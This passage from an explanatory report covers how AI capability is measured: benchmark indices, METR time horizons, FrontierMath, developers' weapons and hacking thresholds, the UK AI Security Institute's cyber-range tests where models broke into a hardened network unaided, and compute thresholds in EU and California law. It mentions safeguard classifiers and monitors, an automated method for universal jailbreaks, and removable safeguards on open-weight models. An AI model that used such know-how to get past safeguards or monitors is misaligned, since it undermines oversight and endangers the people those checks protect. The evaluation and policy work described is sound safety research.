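Like the single number in the earlier worked example, the scale hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better on programming than expected from their number, and worse on a test that uses images. Any wrong answers in the benchmarks that the scale combines also affect it. The scale probably exaggerates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks too, because no model has yet done well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

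Two such scales can disagree about the same model. Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the top score on it, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. But in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses the company's own index, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. So, depending on the index, a reader in September could have concluded that Astra was the most capable model or that it was no better overall than its predecessor.

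### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

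The curve is the logistic one again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in a form equivalent to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a depends on the AI's ability and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(a/b). If a is 4, b is 0.5 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. On a task twice as long, the chance of success falls to about 38%.

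The horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

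The intervals grew because METR was running out of tasks that models fail, and without such tasks it can't put an upper limit on a model's horizon. In March, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May it added a warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR typically has about four people attempt each one. A task that takes a working week would need about 160 hours of professional labour, and some of those people would fail. For 29% of its tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

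Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. METR had added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts Astra's horizon at about a working week and says horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

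### Does replacing a benchmark hide progress?

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI's next test after Tier 4, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, an AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Astra solved two and the four other systems solved none.

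So the best opening scores on successive FrontierMath tests look like this:

| Test | First results | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% |
| Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | By September 2026 | 3% |

The model that scored 3% on the Erdős problems had just scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and it earned that 3% by answering two questions that mathematicians had not solved. Someone who looked only at the newest test would think that AI had made no progress in mathematics in almost two years. The same thing happened in the made-up example, where the reported shortfall was 15 at every step while ability quadrupled.

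Replacing a benchmark reveals progress if people keep the old scores and run the same models on both tests. Keeping only the old test would have hidden more progress, because Tier 4 could hardly measure any improvement over Astra. The replacement also needs to arrive early enough to link the two tests reliably. By the simple formula, Astra's two scores imply that the Erdős problems are about 7 units harder than Tier 4, but one fewer correct answer on either test would shift that estimate by about 0.7 units. A few tests of intermediate difficulty would have made the estimate much more reliable.

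Announcements of famous proofs can't replace fixed tests either. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody knows how many problems an AI attempted for each one it solved.

### Scores and real work

Critics often object that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities, because they consist of tidy, self-contained problems and most jobs don't. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons implied by benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the implied horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the gap was growing.

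Part of that gap may come from the method. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements by METR. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of staff requests are impossible, even a perfect AI cannot reach 80%.

But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models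 such as Claude Opus 5.5.

The objection is a strong reason not to infer from a 97.6% score that AI can replace mathematicians or other workers, but a much weaker reason to think that AI is safe. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the result, because developers can train it on them by trial and error. Breaking into a computer is closer to that kind of task than running a research group is, so a person who sees AI do office work badly could easily underestimate its ability to hack.

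### Who saw Tier 4 fall

Epoch AI set the FrontierMath problems before models were tested on them, but later had to correct some. A score of 100% was an obvious endpoint, but there was no agreement on what reaching it would mean for anything outside mathematics.

OpenAI knew Astra's score first and published it at the launch on 3 September. Within about nine days, Epoch AI had confirmed that no unsolved problems were left. Outsiders could see the scores and the test settings, but only two of the 43 problems. Keeping problems secret means few people can check them for mistakes, but public problems can leak into training data, as those in SWE-bench Verified did.

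The people who ran these tests responded with harder ones. Epoch AI turned to unsolved problems, METR to longer tasks, and OpenAI to SWE-bench Pro.

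## Weapons and hacking thresholds in developers' safety policies

In a safety framework, an AI developer describes dangerous abilities in advance and sets out the safeguards that each one calls for. A model that reaches one of these abilities is meant to trigger those safeguards, whereas a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath obliged nobody to do anything. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework. These policies put into practice the strongest reply to the argument about unnoticed thresholds, which is that safety does not depend on the word "intelligence".

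Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to apply their frameworks to real models. They were fairly good at noticing when a model was near a threshold, but less good at keeping the promised consequences unchanged until then.

### How an ability becomes a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one.

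OpenAI starts with quick automated tests and follows up with slower work, such as expert probing, when the results look worrying. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, but one rated Critical needs them during development, because someone could steal it, or it could do damage itself, before any customer has access.

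Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. The company runs early-warning tests, which should give warning before a model reaches a threshold, and says it also applies some safeguards before then (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Anthropic's policy used to be the most mechanical of the three. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the containment levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level was a package of safeguards, and AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the October 2024 version, describes capability thresholds that trigger an upgrade to the next package. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and reports on the risks of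 Anthropic's models, with the notes on ASLs in an appendix.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but did not announce that the model had crossed the threshold.

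In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model. Those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without AI. Anthropic also tested the model on questions about laboratory work and on longer tasks it had to do by itself, and had biosecurity experts probe it. The results were mixed. Even the planning trial left a large gap in the evidence, because a good plan doesn't show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

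The safeguards were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers that would help with such weapons. It paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It also tightened security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In June 2025, OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own upcoming models. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the agent "did indeed rate 'high'" for biology. OpenAI itself said only that it was treating the agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's tests included long written questions about biological threats and problems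 in diagnosing failed experiments. As safeguards, it used a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology and a slower AI monitor to judge them.

A month later, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the early-warning level for the same family of weapons.

### Crossed, ruled out, or neither

Showing that a model has crossed a threshold takes different evidence from showing that it hasn't, and a test often does neither. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it at least triples a novice's score on some task. A trial can only estimate the effect, so it gives a range of plausible values.

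| Plausible effect of the model | Conclusion | Safeguards if the rule is "act once a crossing is shown" | Safeguards if the rule is "act unless a crossing is ruled out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.4 times | Ruled out | No | No |
| 1.5 to 4 times | Neither | No | Yes |
| 3.4 to 5 times | Crossed | Yes | Yes |

The two rules differ only in the middle row, but small trials with wide ranges will often fall there. Under the first rule, a developer that would rather avoid safeguards can test badly and never show that its model has crossed the threshold, whereas the second rule requires it to test well, because only a precise result can clear the model.

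In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI followed the second rule. It makes sense when releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones. If it does 50 times as much harm, for example, safeguards that work are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 2%.

However, the rule may lead someone who sees "High" or "ASL-3" in a headline to think that the company has found that AI can help novices make biological weapons, when the company has said only that it can't exclude this. Critics of AGI complain about false claims that it has arrived, and this misunderstanding is a mild version of the same problem.

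The doubt can also last a long time. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. The company had backed a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

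Nobody can say when AI crossed the biological threshold, or whether any model had crossed it in 2025. The companies took precautions without having observed a crossing. The argument about unnoticed thresholds implies that people would instead wait for agreement that AI had really crossed the threshold.

### Hacking and the "Critical" rating

Scores on hacking tests rose quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. Axios reported in December that OpenAI was planning as if each new model could reach the High threshold.

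Critical came eight months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a decision from the night before: the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. A model meets that threshold if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working "zero-day" exploits for them, meaning attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about;
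- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

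The threshold was only one of two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved different OpenAI models. A company might have paused after that even without a framework. But Astra was not involved in the break-in, and the additional monitoring of Astra followed directly from the decision of 7 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI had gone from "cannot rule out" to this finding on hacking in 25 days, but it never resolved the same doubt about biology. One likely reason is that testers can safely let a model try to break into a computer, while nobody can responsibly let a novice try to make a weapon.

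The launch came two days later, along with Greg Brockman's announcement of the AGI era. His announcement had no contractual or regulatory effect. The "Critical" rating had far less to do with anyone's idea of intelligence, but it had already changed how OpenAI trained, stored and monitored the model.

### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published outside evidence on 1 December. It tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a new range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the range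 with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

In earlier ranges the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended, with a planted route | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average |
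| Zero Energy: hardened, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

The AI Security Institute reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the easier range. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, always did.

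GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but this doesn't prove that it always wins, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. The difference between Astra and Sol, however, is too large to be due to luck.

The suddenness may come partly from the kind of test. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must succeed at each one without retrying. It finishes 3% of the time if it is 90% reliable at each step, 52% if it is 98% reliable, and 85% if it is 99.5% reliable. Real models can retry, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that a developer who waits for a model to complete a whole attack may get very little warning, and that counting completed steps gives more. In April, Mythos Preview completed two-thirds of the steps on average but finished the whole attack in less than a third of its attempts.

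The conditions of the December test limit the conclusions it supports. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The test may also understate what a model can do because its budget was limited, and Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

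### Does the result support "Critical"?

The AI Security Institute says the result meets the second part of the definition, which describes a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. The models had such a goal and found attack routes that nobody had planted. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), they needed no human help. They also formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

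OpenAI never published a measure of how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, so it plausibly qualifies. But if a hardened target must have people defending it, the institute hasn't tested the threshold yet. The models also effectively started with a foothold, so the result is better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside.

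The first part of the definition, about zero-day exploits, needs a different kind of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. These results show a large improvement, but they are hard to reconcile with the definition's wording, "all severity levels" and "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's plain-language summary in September left out the phrase about severity and referred to "many well-protected systems".

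Either part is enough, so Astra can qualify as Critical on the second alone. OpenAI also had its own evidence. If the company erred, it was probably on the side of caution, because it gave the model its most demanding rating three months before the institute published its findings.

### Rewriting the policies

A developer that describes a dangerous ability in advance and measures it well can still change what it has promised to do. Developers have often revised their policies, sometimes just before a model came close to a threshold.

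| Date | Change | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI replaces its rules on which models it may release | It treats ChatGPT agent as High three months later |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | It releases Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its original promise to pause | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones by April |
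| August 2026 | OpenAI says it will revise its framework | It rates Astra Critical two weeks later |

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document", so it never promised to keep the text fixed. Under that version, OpenAI scored each model again after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the new score was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the score was High or lower. In 2025 the company replaced these scores with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The change is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had always judged for itself how much its safeguards reduced the score. But the earlier rule required the company to publish a rating that outsiders could dispute.

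OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the rewrite focuses more sharply on the most important risks, with stronger requirements and clearer guidance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, found the High threshold for hacking vague. The threshold mentions "automating" attacks, but AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The critique also found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide, and said the Critical threshold, which a model reached less than 17 months later, sounded "extremely high".

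The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. The company had therefore published a threshold without deciding what safeguards it would need to go past it. It defined stricter security requirements in the weeks after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and was still putting them in place when it decided that Astra might be Critical. By 18 August, some of Astra's training met the requirements, but a significant number of other jobs were still paused. The halt partly served its purpose, but OpenAI was setting the standard while a finished or nearly finished product was waiting on it.

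Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's plan to replace the framework. OpenAI's reason was that risk now arises during training and testing as well as after release, and the old framework did not bring together the safeguards for those stages. That seems right, given what happened in July. But Astra went on sale before the new framework existed. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

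Anthropic gave up more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, just before Opus 4, it changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who already had access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic considered this a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that many employees had such access and that the company had weakened the standard a week before announcing that it had met the requirements.

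Then version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. The company argued that governments had been slow to act, that some of the higher safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve, and that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It kept a narrower commitment to delay in certain circumstances, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

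These are serious reasons, and Anthropic stated them openly, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023. People wanted a promise to pause because competition would discourage developers from pausing, so a promise that a developer drops under competitive pressure provides much less assurance than it seemed to.

The timing in the table doesn't prove that the companies were trying to avoid their own rules. People often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to use it. Anthropic also took its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, and at that rate almost any release will come soon after a revision.

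The definitions of dangerous hacking ability hardly changed. OpenAI judged Astra in August 2026 by the definition of Critical that it had published in April 2025. In the worked example, the standard rose by 10 whenever ability did, but here it stayed the same while ability reached it, and the companies changed their obligations when that happened. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because in September 2025 it "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. A sharper definition is easier to test but can leave out lesser dangers. The company has since added a new category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new category but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

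Developers also choose which abilities to list. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion there and left it to its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. One of them presumably made the wrong choice, and a developer that tests only for the dangers its policy lists will not detect the others.

### Beyond a single company

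A threshold in one company's policy protects the public only if the safeguards hold and nobody else releases the same ability without them. Both conditions are doubtful. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates "universal jailbreaks" even for the best-defended systems. These are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests.

The institute also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. In hacking, recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. OpenAI's rating will have given defenders a few months to prepare, but the company's safeguards won't restrain anyone using the open model.

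### Who knew, and who judged

The companies published these thresholds in advance and defined them in words. None of them published a score that would settle whether a model had crossed one, so each decision relied on judgement.

The developers knew before the public did. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them, about four weeks before the launch, whereas DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first win over a professional secret for three months. Outsiders did not learn how long Astra had had the abilities before OpenAI tested for them.

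Outsiders could check the hacking result better than the biological ones. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before OpenAI released the model with the same Critical rating. In biology, companies withhold details that could help someone make a weapon, so the public has to take more on trust. It also has to trust the people who assess the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, weeks before the decision on Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

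Action followed in every case, unlike with chess, the Turing test and AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before releasing the models, and OpenAI delayed some of its research. OpenAI also gave only approved security users access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests. After the December result, the National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI had changed the risks for every organisation, including those that have never used an OpenAI model.

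## Computing-power thresholds in law

Developers' safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model has them. Lawmakers in the European Union and California instead set numerical thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Extra rules apply above 10²⁵ operations in the EU and above 10²⁶ in California.

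Neither threshold has changed since lawmakers set it. Developers have since learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a very capable model can now fall below the thresholds.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can work out training compute before it trains anything. For a typical language model, the total is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

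where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Any later reinforcement learning adds to the total.

A developer can calculate how much computing power a model's training will use while it is still ordering chips, before there is a model to test for hacking ability. The calculation also doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

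The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes small organisations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to do that many, so a developer would need about 10,000 chips running for nine or ten months. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million.

### The figures in force

The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the US government about training runs of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* credits it with inspiring the high thresholds in later American bills.

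The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that qualify it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this. Otherwise it must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the current text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 10²⁵.

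California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025. It has three definitions, which appear in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*:

- A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

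California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

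### How a fixed number falls behind

Ho and colleagues used their common scale of ability to estimate how quickly training gets more efficient. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in ability came from compute and not from better methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year.

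If b rises by 0.297, the natural logarithm of compute can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, without any loss of ability. This divides the compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

The table starts with a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. It includes the central estimate, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, and the lowest and highest results from the three LLaMA families.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs less than 10²⁵ |
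|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

At the central rate of sixfold a year, an ability that California's threshold only just covers today would fall below the EU's lower threshold in a little over a year. The 10²⁶ figure dates from October 2023. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations then would now, three years later, need 216 times fewer, or about 4.6 × 10²³.

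I wouldn't lean on that last figure, though.

Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and they distrust the LLaMA 3.1 models that gave the twentyfold estimate. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains why it may not in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, a new design might save only 10% on a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If many improvements work like that, people with little compute gain less than the table implies, and the table's smallest figures are too low.

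Greater efficiency does not by itself bring the best models under a threshold. Leading developers could use the gains to train better models with as much compute as before. The law would then cover the first models to reach each new ability, but not later models from other developers that matched it with compute below the threshold.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

That was a reasonable picture until 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

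*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California also counts reinforcement learning, so the models aren't below the threshold merely because Anthropic left out part of the training.

Unlike the standard in the earlier worked example, which kept rising, California's definition stays fixed, and models can improve without meeting it. The effect on an observer is much the same, because someone who checked most of the year's new Claude models against the definition would have kept concluding that they were not frontier models, even as they improved.

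### Which models the laws still cover

SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic as a company. A single training run above 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But several of the law's duties apply to particular models, so a covered company can still release a model that needs no transparency report.

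| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10²⁶ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model; more duties if the developer's revenue is above $500 million |
| Model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, from a company that has also trained a larger one | Presumed to have systemic risk | Company covered, but not this model |
| The same model, from a company that has never passed 10²⁶ | Presumed to have systemic risk | Neither covered |
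| Model below 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |

Kaplan's disclosure is less of a problem for the EU's law, because its threshold is ten times lower than California's and the Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of other general-purpose models still have lighter duties, such as technical documentation. However, the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. California's rules on internal use go further here, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

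### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) support using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments are then used to decide what safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

A first filter can be too broad, since a false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork. But it must not miss many dangerous models, because nobody will examine those more closely. Kaplan's disclosure concerns possible misses, so it is a more serious problem for this defence than the usual complaint that compute is a crude measure of ability.

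The most dangerous abilities may still need a great deal of compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. Another year of improvement would bring that figure below the threshold.

Training compute also doesn't account for changes made after training. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, with no additional training.

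### What could replace it

The obvious fix is to change the threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, as Epoch AI has pointed out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update its threshold, with tens of models about to pass it. A tenfold increase would cover fewer models, but it would also remove the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026.

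A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of its computing power. That would keep the list of covered models short. It would also bring back the moving standard from the worked example, because a dangerous model would drop off the list as other models grew, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

Capability tests directly measure what matters. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. But a developer must test a model to learn whether the law requires testing, which again rewards bad testing. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, and a statute takes longer to replace than a benchmark.

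OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. This measure falls somewhere between compute and capability tests. It would reflect improvements from more efficient methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss much of an improvement in hacking.

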